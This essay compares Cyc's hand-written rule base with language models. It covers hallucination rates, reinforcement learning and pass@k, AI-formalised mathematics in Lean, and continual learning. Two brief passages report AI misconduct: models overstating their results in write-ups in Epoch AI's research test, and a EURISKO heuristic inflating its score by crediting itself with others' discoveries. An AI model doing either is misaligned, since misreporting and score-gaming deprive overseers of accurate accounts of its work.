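The rate excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not what share of all its answers are false. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still ranks Astra second for the number of questions it answered correctly.

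A model can therefore know a great deal and still guess often. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly. From these figures we can work out roughly how each model's answers divide up:

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
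|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | About 69% |

The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Leaving aside partly right answers, about one in 14 of Carbon's answers was wrong, compared with about one in four of Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1 got more answers right, so someone who can check them may prefer it, but Carbon would be safer for someone who can't.

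Leaked questions probably don't explain these results. Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets of questions differed by only 0.2 points.

The rate of guessing can also change quickly from one generation to the next. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test, compared with 4% and 11% for its successors. The questions changed somewhat in between, but hardly enough to explain such a large fall. Developers can apparently do a lot to make a model decline to answer instead of guessing, even if it still can't answer correctly.

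### Absurd deductions and plausible inventions

Cyc made a different kind of mistake. In an often-told example from its early years, Cyc received a story about a man called Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. It had a rule that people have no electrical parts, and it treated the razor as part of Fred while he was shaving, so it asked whether he was still a person. Each step was reasonable given the information Cyc had, but that information didn't include the fact that holding a thing doesn't make it part of your body.

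Missing exceptions cause the same problem. Lenat's default rule that people can see each other's noses, for example, fails in total darkness. If nobody has entered that exception, Cyc will conclude that two people in an unlit cellar can see each other's noses. When Cyc has no relevant rule at all, it usually gives no answer.

A language model is much less likely to produce a question like Cyc's about whether Fred is a person, because nothing like that appears in ordinary writing about shaving. Its typical mistake is to supply a false name, date or title of the right kind, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he hadn't written. Cyc's question is obviously absurd, but a user would have to know the literature or look up the paper to notice the model's mistake. This often makes the model's mistake more dangerous, even if it is less frequent.

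Both kinds of system are brittle, but they fail on different kinds of questions. Rule-based programs failed on questions that went beyond what their builders had entered. One that solved 69% of a selected group of Winograd sentences did no better than chance on another group. Language models now do well on most everyday questions and many unfamiliar ones, but fail more often on rare facts. We can't compare the two approaches' error rates because Cycorp published none.

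The two approaches also differ in how people correct their errors. Cyc can list the steps that led to its question about Fred, so an engineer can find the gap and add a rule about holding things, which also covers umbrellas and telephones. But the engineer finds the next gap only after Cyc produces another absurd result. A language model has no single rule to correct, but a change in training can make it more cautious about thousands of subjects at once, including ones where nobody has yet caught it inventing an answer.

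## Whether either kind of system goes on learning by itself

Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would go on learning by reading and then by experiment, and people would stop correcting and extending it. In 1989 he said he would teach it with a carefully graded series of readings, thought-provoking questions, and a good metaphor whenever it got stuck. Cyc never reached that stage. At most, it helped its staff by suggesting values while they copied and edited entries and by flagging conflicts and gaps.

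Language models learn from text without anyone first writing rules for them. But developers choose the text and decide when training stops, and the model's parameters then stay fixed. Pretraining also doesn't speed up the way Lenat predicted. In Hoffmann's formula, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited text takes about 12 times as much text (about 7 times with the corrected constants), however much text the model has already been trained on. This doesn't quite refute Lenat, because what remains to be learned also gets rarer and harder.

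### Releasing what is already there

Lenat's early work had made him suspicious of programs that seemed to learn. One of them, PUP5, wrote computer programs, but he had built it in a way that guaranteed it would write one particular program. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought they had learned nothing about intelligence from its success. A program like this only outputs knowledge that its makers put in. They wanted programs that could surprise their builders, which AM and EURISKO did for a while.

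Researchers now argue over a similar criticism of reinforcement learning. After pretraining, developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The model writes several solutions to each, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model is rewarded only for solutions it already produces occasionally, although the process looks like learning by experiment because people don't have to write the solutions.

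Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested what such training adds by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at problem A but makes it lose a rare solution to problem B:

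| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 58% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

After training, the model does far better with one attempt per problem but already does worse with ten. Pass@1 alone does not show that the model can now solve one fewer problem.

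Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

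The researchers read one base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. On a harder test, the trained model solved hardly any problems that the base model could not. But training a small model on solutions written by a stronger model raised the small model's score no matter how many attempts it was allowed. In these experiments, new methods came from outside the model, which fits Lenat's charge.

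Some later results agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much longer training did modestly improve reasoning, though.

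The pattern also appears with plain facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on trivia before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were clearly better with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Training had mostly made it easier for the models to recall facts they already held. This is to be expected, because a model rewarded for naming the right founding year can learn the year only if it happens to guess it.

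What counts as "already in the base model," however, depends on how many attempts the model is allowed, and 256 is only one possible limit. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that picked tokens at random would solve any problem if it had enough attempts.

### Problems just out of reach

The most common training method of this kind compares a model's attempts at the same problem. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training then uses this formula:

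```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong attempt's is about −0.38. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts are wrong in 85% of groups.

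Problems the model always solves also give zero advantages, so it learns only from problems it solves some of the time. Lenat had made a similar point, that learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (not the Yue of the pass@k study) tested this idea under controlled conditions in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained small networks on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them by reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. Reinforcement learning on problems of 7 to 10 operations made the networks more reliable on lengths covered in pretraining, but did not raise pass@128 there. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the networks could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems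 of 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved.

Zhang and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement. Studies that found no new ability mostly used ordinary mathematics and coding problems, which pretraining had already covered well.

They also varied how often the pretraining text included a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning could extend the networks' skills to that setting when it made up 1% of the text, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. This resembles Lenat's claim that a learner has to start with some relevant knowledge, although 1% is far less than he had in mind. The researchers recommend regularly retesting the model to find which problems have come within reach, which is an automatic version of Lenat's graded readings.

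Longer training can also help. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, reports training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics, coding, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it tended to improve most where the starting model was weakest. This is direct evidence against a fixed ceiling, though it comes from one small model.

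A trained model can gain and lose abilities at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but as training went on, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) can therefore stay the same even when the model has learned a good deal.

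Cai and colleagues got past the zero-advantage problem by training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the limits of the model's ability, trained it on solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Lenat had also kept AM going by intervening from outside. Cai's models needed only a few dozen examples, but the researchers still had to supply them.

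*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such limits. It proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from whether final answers are right may need exponentially many attempts to improve much on its base model. Practical problems may be easier, but the proof shows how much such methods can depend on the model they start from.

### When a task takes many steps

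The distinction between gaining new abilities and using old ones more reliably matters less on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will complete the task about 12% of the time. Each step was within the base model's ability, but for practical purposes the trained model can do something new.

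*KARL* (2026) reports a result like this for a model that searches for information over many steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base models in Yue's experiments sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied where such gains come from in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained models on tasks such as writing, running and fixing code, and finding a path across a simulated frozen lake. Unlike most of the models Yue's team tested, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models when both were given more attempts. But when the researchers put both models in the same situation, the trained one chose the better next step in only 46.8% of coding cases and 42.8%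 of lake cases.

The trained models recovered better from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better choice in about two-thirds of cases. Starting from the same errors, it finished 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. But its advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the researchers allowed only a few steps.

My example of 20 independent steps is therefore too simple, because these models improved mainly by repairing errors and hardly at all by avoiding them. But the ability to recover from errors is a large part of what brittle systems lack, and it helps explain how a model could solve harder problems without obviously improving at individual steps.

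### Discoveries in mathematics

Lenat's last stage was original research. Language models have now produced a good deal of it, at least in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems.

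In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. An operator moves the points of a space according to a fixed rule, and an invariant subspace is a smaller part of the space that the operator never moves anything out of. When a globe spins, for example, the line through its poles stays where it is. The problem was whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind, on a space with infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. Claude constructed an operator of this kind that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the argument takes five pages and that Anthropic's researchers and computer proof checkers confirmed it.

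Nobody could have put these answers into the models, because nobody had them. The models may have built the proofs largely from methods in published papers, but mathematicians also build proofs this way. Lenat and Feigenbaum's standard was whether a program can surprise its builders, and by that standard the models do more than release stored knowledge. They also went far beyond AM, whose best-known discoveries were already familiar to mathematicians.

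AM was closer to what Lenat wanted in another respect, because it stored each concept it found and used it to look for the next. A language model with fixed parameters retains nothing from a proof after the session ends. For a later session or model to use the proof, someone has to add it to the prompt or the training data. Lenat and Feigenbaum also left open whether discovery would speed up or slow down once a program had passed the limits of human knowledge, and one large release of proofs can't settle that question.

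### Why checkable answers matter

Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each attempt. In a thousand attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one valid proof. It needs a reliable check to pick that proof out from some 999 failures and so make a discovery. The same check can supply the reward for further training. Pass@k can therefore measure a useful ability in mathematics, whereas someone who wants advice about a family quarrel can't pick out the best of a thousand answers so easily.

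The rule-based systems lacked such a check. NELL became less accurate because it treated its own mistakes as evidence. Cycorp's staff had to review what Cyc read. One of EURISKO's heuristics reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good.

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton gave a related reason why mathematics and board games suit current methods. The rules of logic or of the game already specify the effect of every move. In most of life, a program would have to learn what its actions do and then plan with that knowledge. He thinks the field has hardly any examples of programs that do both.

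### Trying to invent a training method

A system that could improve its own way of learning would come closest to Lenat's hopes. The research group Epoch AI tested part of this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

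Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show how much they could have invented.

This is only one task, but it suggests that models which settle famous problems in mathematics can't do every kind of research. The computation needed to check an idea may explain part of the difference. A computer can measure how well a training method works, but each measurement requires training a network, so a model can't try thousands of ideas and keep the one that succeeds. It needs good judgment about which few to try. Lenat built AM and EURISKO around rules of thumb for that kind of judgment.

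### Models that stop learning after training

Continual learning means lasting acquisition of knowledge and skill while a system is in use. Sutton dislikes the term, because he thinks all learning is continual and that a system which stops learning is the odd one. In the Sequoia interview, he and Javed argued that language models are odd in this way, since "the weights never change" during use. (Weights are parameters.)

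A model can still use new information in its prompt, including notes from earlier sessions. The interviewers suggested that this might be enough, with shared skills in the parameters and personal details in the prompt. Javed agreed that both have a place but thought the parameters must change too. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. They have to rebuild a basic skill, and it is hard to see how a written reminder could replace the practice.

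Sutton and Javed make a more general argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any system in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Any stored picture of it is therefore a rough approximation, and a system has to keep adjusting that picture to the part of the world it is in. Cyc's builders faced the same difficulty when they tried to write down what everyone knows.

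Updating a language model after every conversation tends to damage what it learned earlier. Each parameter contributes to many predictions, so shifting thousands of them to fit one new example also changes the model's answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting. It is much less of a problem for a rule base. Cycorp's staff could add one assertion and leave the other 30 million unchanged, although they still had to check for conflicts.

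One way to avoid forgetting is to train on many new examples together. Javed said that the coding company Cursor does this with two of its models, collecting data from many users before each update. He accepts this as continual learning but thinks it is inefficient. Someone who wants to teach a model a personal way of working has to compete with 100,000 other users, and most applications don't produce enough data for such updates.

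Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and described a cure in two parts:

- Each parameter gets its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it. The system learns these step sizes too. Most would be tiny, so a new example would leave most of the network's knowledge alone.
- The system keeps adding new units with random starting values and lets training find out which are useful. An ordinary network starts with random values and gradually uses up that variety, which makes later learning harder.

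The second part comes from continual backprop, an algorithm that Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Javed doesn't think developers could simply apply these methods to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from the start, so that it learned how to learn as well as what to know. Javed and Sutton's company, Oak Lab, aims to do this, and they hope to have much better methods within a couple of years. They therefore have a stake in the claim, and they haven't yet demonstrated it on a large language model.

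### How many examples a model needs

Learning during use is also hard because language models need so many examples. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in 200 million words over 100,000 waking hours. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is around a trillion words, or about 5,000 times as many. If a model needs that much text to learn what people learn from far less, a few conversations with one user won't teach it much.

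In an essay on this gap, Dwarkesh Patel argues that larger networks won't close it. He writes that a model with infinitely many parameters would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. Hoffmann's formula supports the general point. Under that formula, an infinitely large network would need about a quarter of Chinchilla's training text to match its loss, or about a seventh with the corrected constants.

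Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One is that text prediction is an unfair basis for comparing models with people, because people would do badly at it, while a model may learn a new language from material in its prompt faster than a person would. The other is that a small fall in loss could greatly change how quickly a model learns new tasks. This is plausible, since GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples in its prompt came with a fairly modest fall in loss. But a model doesn't retain what it learns from a prompt.

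Another reader thought the interest in continual learning and sample efficiency was a mistake, because developers gain more by building on a technology's strengths than by fixing its weaknesses. Patel replied that companies have good reason to keep scaling what works, but that comparing models with people shows what is still missing. He thinks models that learned as efficiently as people would be far more powerful than current ones, since they could also work faster and share what they learned.

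According to one reader, Patel describes a plan to automate AI research and let the automated researchers work out how to learn from fewer examples. The reader called this circular. Another replied that an inefficient learner can find an efficient method if it searches long enough, though at great expense. That is logically possible, but Epoch AI's test suggests that the search would have been slow with mid-2026 models.

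Until someone finds such a method, developers can fill the gaps by paying specialists to write examples and marking schemes for particular skills, as companies now do. If every new skill takes hundreds of specialists, as one of Patel's readers pointed out, their supply could limit progress more than the supply of chips, a problem Cycorp had from the beginning.

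## Joining language models to explicit rules and proof checkers

Cycorp's staff checked everything that went into Cyc, so it grew slowly. Language models produce statements far faster than anyone can check them. Lenat proposed combining Cyc and language models in his last paper, written with Marcus.

### What Lenat and Marcus proposed

Lenat and Marcus listed sixteen capabilities of an AI that people could trust where mistakes have serious consequences. Many go beyond correct reasoning. The system should withdraw earlier answers when it learns something new, weigh arguments for and against, identify the limits of its knowledge, and follow ethical principles that anyone it affects can inspect. Lenat and Marcus thought the language models of 2023 did poorly on most of the list. They thought Cyc had a workable solution for each item, but often lacked the necessary knowledge, speed and command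 of English.

They suggested several ways for the two to help each other:

- Cyc would check a model's claims and reject false ones. A model could also check Cyc, because a conclusion that resembles almost nothing people have written deserves suspicion. This might have caught Cyc's question about whether Fred was still a person while shaving.
- Cyc would write training text by deriving millions or billions of statements too obvious for people to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.
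- A model would translate English into Cyc's formal language.
- Cyc would draw new conclusions from a conversation, and a model could put them into English.
- Cyc would supply the reasons and sources behind an answer.

Translating English into Cyc's formal language mattered most, because Cyc couldn't learn by reading without it. Lenat and Marcus describe a test in which GPT-3 had to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day. The result amazed Cyc's team at first glance, but it ended with `(touched ?object ?date)`, which means that the date touched the object. It also used the wrong names for several relations and had no term for "you".

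Lenat and Marcus thought that a language model's garbled translation of an English sentence into Cyc's logic might still be useful. Cyc would repair the translation using the English sentence as a guide, then check whether it could already prove or disprove the result. Cyc could also help train the model to translate. It could already turn its own assertions into English, so the model could translate that English back into logic, and Cyc could correct the result against the original assertion. In principle, this would supply tens of millions of training examples with known answers.

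### Liu's objection

Liu thinks this plan nearly contradicts Lenat's reasons for writing Cyc by hand. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Lenat held that understanding a sentence takes common sense, as the pair about the police and the protestors shows.
2. Cyc's templates turn formal statements into English mechanically, without common sense.
3. Suppose a program translates Japanese into English by way of Cyc's formal language. The second half takes no common sense, so the first half must take all of it.
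4. Lenat also held that a network trained only on text has no common sense. It should therefore be unable to turn Japanese or English into formal statements.
5. Yet Lenat and Marcus hoped that networks would do this for Cyc.

If a network can do the task, it must have learned the necessary common sense from text, without anyone having to write that knowledge by hand first.

The third step is a little hasty, because ordinary translation can take less common sense than formal translation. Someone translating Winograd's sentence about the councilmen into German can write "sie" for "they", which is just as ambiguous, but someone translating it into logic has to decide who feared violence. A network that is good at one kind of translation may therefore be bad at the other. But since formal translation is the harder test, a network that passes it is even better evidence for Liu's conclusion.

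The best reply on Lenat's behalf is that the network would not work alone. GPT-3's draft looked like the right kind of formula but described a date as touching an object. Cyc could reject that because it contains explicit knowledge about dates and physical objects. On this view, the network only has to produce a rough draft, because the hand-written rules supply the common sense.

This reply was reasonable for GPT-3, but it gets weaker as the drafts improve. Networks had already reached about 90% on the original Winograd sentences without a rule base, so they could resolve many of the ambiguities that make formal translation hard. A hand-checked rule base could still help catch the remaining errors, which would be a good reason to have Cyc but doesn't support Lenat's belief that Cyc had to come first.

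### Models that write rules and models that use them

In 2022 Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 write millions of everyday if-then statements about what people are likely to want, feel or do after an event. The collection was about ten times the size of an earlier one written by people. A second network, trained on human judgments, then filtered out bad statements. Human raters accepted a larger share of the remaining statements than of the hand-written ones. Because the statements were short English phrases, the result was closer to ConceptNet than to Cyc.

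A language model can also translate for a separate rule engine. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems built on an engine called s(CASP). The engine is goal-directed, which means it works backwards from a question, as in the Socrates example. It is open-source and relies on a few general mechanisms instead of Cyc's 1,100 engines.

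In one chatbot, a language model turns the user's words into formal facts, s(CASP) reasons from them, and the model puts the result into English. Under one rule, two films are related if the same person acted in both, so the chatbot can move from talking about *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can*, which also stars Leonardo DiCaprio. Related programs learn rules from examples. Given data on one bird that flies and a penguin that doesn't, such a program learns that birds fly unless they are penguins.

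Tudor and colleagues argue that AI needs encoded common sense and a capable reasoner, not larger networks. Their chatbot is weak evidence for this because its language model supplies some of the common sense. The model also helped link *Titanic* to a Batman film because a hero sacrifices himself for others in both. The evidence is also weak because a chatbot that discusses films needs far fewer rules than Cyc, so its reasoner can find the relevant ones more easily.

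In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) call for something more like a new Cyc. Their paper, which Forbus co-authored, came out of a workshop of over 50 researchers. They want a store of knowledge that people can inspect and verify, in modules that engineers can install as easily as other software. A nonprofit foundation would manage it under an open licence, because they think restricted access kept Cyc from spreading.

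They expect language models to draft knowledge, interview experts and help users find their way around. But they call human oversight "indispensable" and want people to validate what the models write. A reviewer would have to notice, for example, that "contains" means different things in "the bottle contains wine" and "wine contains alcohol".

Chaudhri and colleagues also mention Lean, a formal language for mathematics, as a more expressive way to record scientific knowledge, but warn that it is hard to use for people who don't work in formal logic. Little more than a year later, language models were writing millions of lines of Lean.

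### Millions of lines of checked mathematics

Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A core program, the kernel, checks every logical step. Once someone has declared what kinds of things `Human`, `Mortal` and `socrates` are, the Socrates argument looks like this:

```
theorem socrates_is_mortal
    (rule : ∀ x, Human x → Mortal x)
    (fact : Human socrates) :
    Mortal socrates :=
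  rule socrates fact
```

The lines in brackets are the two assumptions, and ∀ means "for every". The fourth line is the conclusion, and the last line is the proof, which applies the rule to Socrates. Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it.

In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, started a multi-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing its proof in a language like Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days, largely by itself, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude worked from a known proof. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, it followed a 1995 account of the original argument, whereas Buzzard was formalising a more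 modern one.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math formalised a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 2.05 million declarations, the separate entries in a Lean library, such as definitions and theorems.

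| | Size | Time | Who or what checks an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | About 30 million assertions | 38 years | Cycorp's staff |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 11 days | Lean |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | 24 days | Lean |

The agents on the second project added about 85,000 declarations a day, while Cyc averaged about 2,200 new assertions a day. Declarations and assertions aren't equivalent units, but a declaration, at 21 lines on average, is probably longer than most assertions.

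Automatic checking makes this speed possible. The Fermat project used about 6 billion output tokens, according to *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. That is about 460 tokens for each finished line, far more than a line normally contains, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, planning and failed attempts. Lean rejects failed proofs automatically, so they can't lead to further errors as NELL's mistakes did. Human review of the 2.05 million declarations, at one a minute, would take 17 person-years.

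People still have to check that the theorem means what they intended. If the definition of a simple group were wrong, Lean would accept a valid proof of a different theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Nobody needs to read all the intermediate theorems. Even if one differs from the version in the textbook, it is true as written, and the final theorem still follows. A library for general use needs more human checking, because later work may depend on any of its definitions. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes such a library, with 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Each declaration links to the original text, so mathematicians can compare the two.

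The agents' work also exposed mistakes in published proofs. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof of the classification had to depart from the published one. The most serious problem was in a published argument for one of the theorems the classification depends on, and the formal proof uses a different argument to avoid it.

### Checking everyday knowledge

In the Socrates example, Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so it would also accept a false rule, such as one stating that all humans are blond. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a long proof can rest on a few axioms and some carefully checked definitions. In everyday knowledge, nearly every rule is a separate claim about the world, and most are true only by default.

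Lenat and Marcus give an example in which most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria, a city in the Basque Country, speak mainly Basque. If Fred lives in Vitoria, Cyc prefers the more specific argument and concludes that he speaks Basque. The reasoning is sensible, but most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, and logic alone wouldn't reveal that. Lenat and Marcus present the claim about Vitoria only as a supposition, but a language model might enter it as a fact. Cyc flags conflicting assertions, but this one might not conflict with anything in the rule base.

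If a language model drafted a new rule base of Cyc's size and three-quarters of its drafts were good, people would have to review 40 million drafts to get 30 million assertions. At five minutes per draft, which allows time to judge generality and context, the review would take about 1,700 person-years, nearly as much labour as Cyc itself took.

A second model could do some of the checking, but it might share the first one's mistakes. Checking is easier where people have already written the rules down. Chaudhri and colleagues give income tax as a case where explicit knowledge works well. A reviewer can compare a tax rule with the law, but has no such text to consult for a rule about what people normally do at a birthday party.

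### What part scale played

Mathematics now has a rule base that grew much as Lenat hoped Cyc would. People spent years building Mathlib by hand, and Claude then wrote more than five times as much code in 11 days. Axiom says its own library was possible only because people had built Lean and Mathlib first. It also says that in fields with a well-developed library, mathematicians can often formalise new results soon after discovering them. This resembles Lenat and Feigenbaum's crossover from hand entry to reading, except that the reading was done by a language model that had learned to read from ordinary text.

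These projects support the optimists' view that manual work held Cyc back. But they removed two kinds of manual work at once, and there is still no automatic way to do one of them, checking, for everyday knowledge.

Both projects are poor evidence about scale alone, because they depended on proofs that mathematicians had already published, a hand-written library and a reliable checker. The Fermat project also needed better software for coordinating its agents. According to 华尔街见闻, the agents at first lost track of the project as it grew, and code from those attempts makes up only about 7% of the finished proof, excluding routine code. The turning point was a platform called Prove2Me, which maps which theorems the agents have proved and what each theorem depends on.

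Better models mattered too. Buzzard already had Lean and Mathlib in 2024 and still planned for years of work. But models have since changed in training methods as well as size, so measuring what scale contributed would require testing models that differ only in scale with the same library, checker and software. Without such a comparison, a hybrid's success doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough, and hybrids could keep improving even if scale alone stopped helping.

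## Whether further gains from scale alone should be expected

Pessimists treat Cyc's history as a forecast for language models. How much this forecast is worth depends partly on how far Cyc actually grew.

### Two rates of growth

Cyc's rule base grew thirtyfold in 32 years, doubling about every six and a half years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the computation used to train a leading language model has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, or grown fivefold each year. At that rate, it grows thirtyfold in a little over two years.

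Assertions are more like parameters or text than like computation, though. If developers enlarge the network and its training text in equal proportion, as Hoffmann's team advised, each doubles about every ten months, still more than seven times as fast as Cyc. The benefit grows much more slowly. By Hoffmann's formula, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 100 times the computation, or almost three years at the current rate of growth.

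Thirtyfold growth would have been a poor test of scaling language models. A model thirty times the size of the smallest GPT-2 would have 3.5 billion parameters, but GPT-3 began to manage problems such as three-digit addition only at 13 billion. Someone who had stopped at 3.5 billion could have concluded that larger networks don't learn arithmetic.

Lenat couldn't easily have argued that Cyc was still too small, because he had said how much knowledge it would need. His estimates ranged from under a million entries to 50 million, and Cyc passed all but the highest. Its growth was therefore a fair test of his threshold, but it shows little about what rule bases in general could do, because nobody has built a much larger one in a language as expressive as Cyc's. Some companies have databases with a billion or more facts, but these mostly store simple links.

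Nobody has spent an amount on a rule base comparable to what companies spend on language models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cyc cost $200 million over 38 years, which would cover about two days of that spending.

### What one failure can show

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that accumulating knowledge can produce general intelligence and that it can't. If it can't, Cyc was bound to fail. If it can, Cyc might have failed anyway, because its staff were too slow or its formal language was unsuitable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the following results:

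| Cyc's chance of success if accumulation can work | Belief, after Cyc's failure, that accumulation can't work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

In the middle row, for example, the calculation is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Lenat was confident in the mid-1990s, so he belonged near the bottom row, and Cyc's failure should have changed his mind a lot. Someone who always thought hand-written logic was hopeless belongs near the top row and learns almost nothing about language models from Cyc.

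Other failed projects are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Cyc and ABBYY's translation system both had trouble turning ordinary sentences into formal ones. If both failed for that reason, the two failures together are only slightly more informative than one. The choice of which projects to count also matters, because neural networks and chess programs disappointed people for decades before they worked.

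### The first-step fallacy

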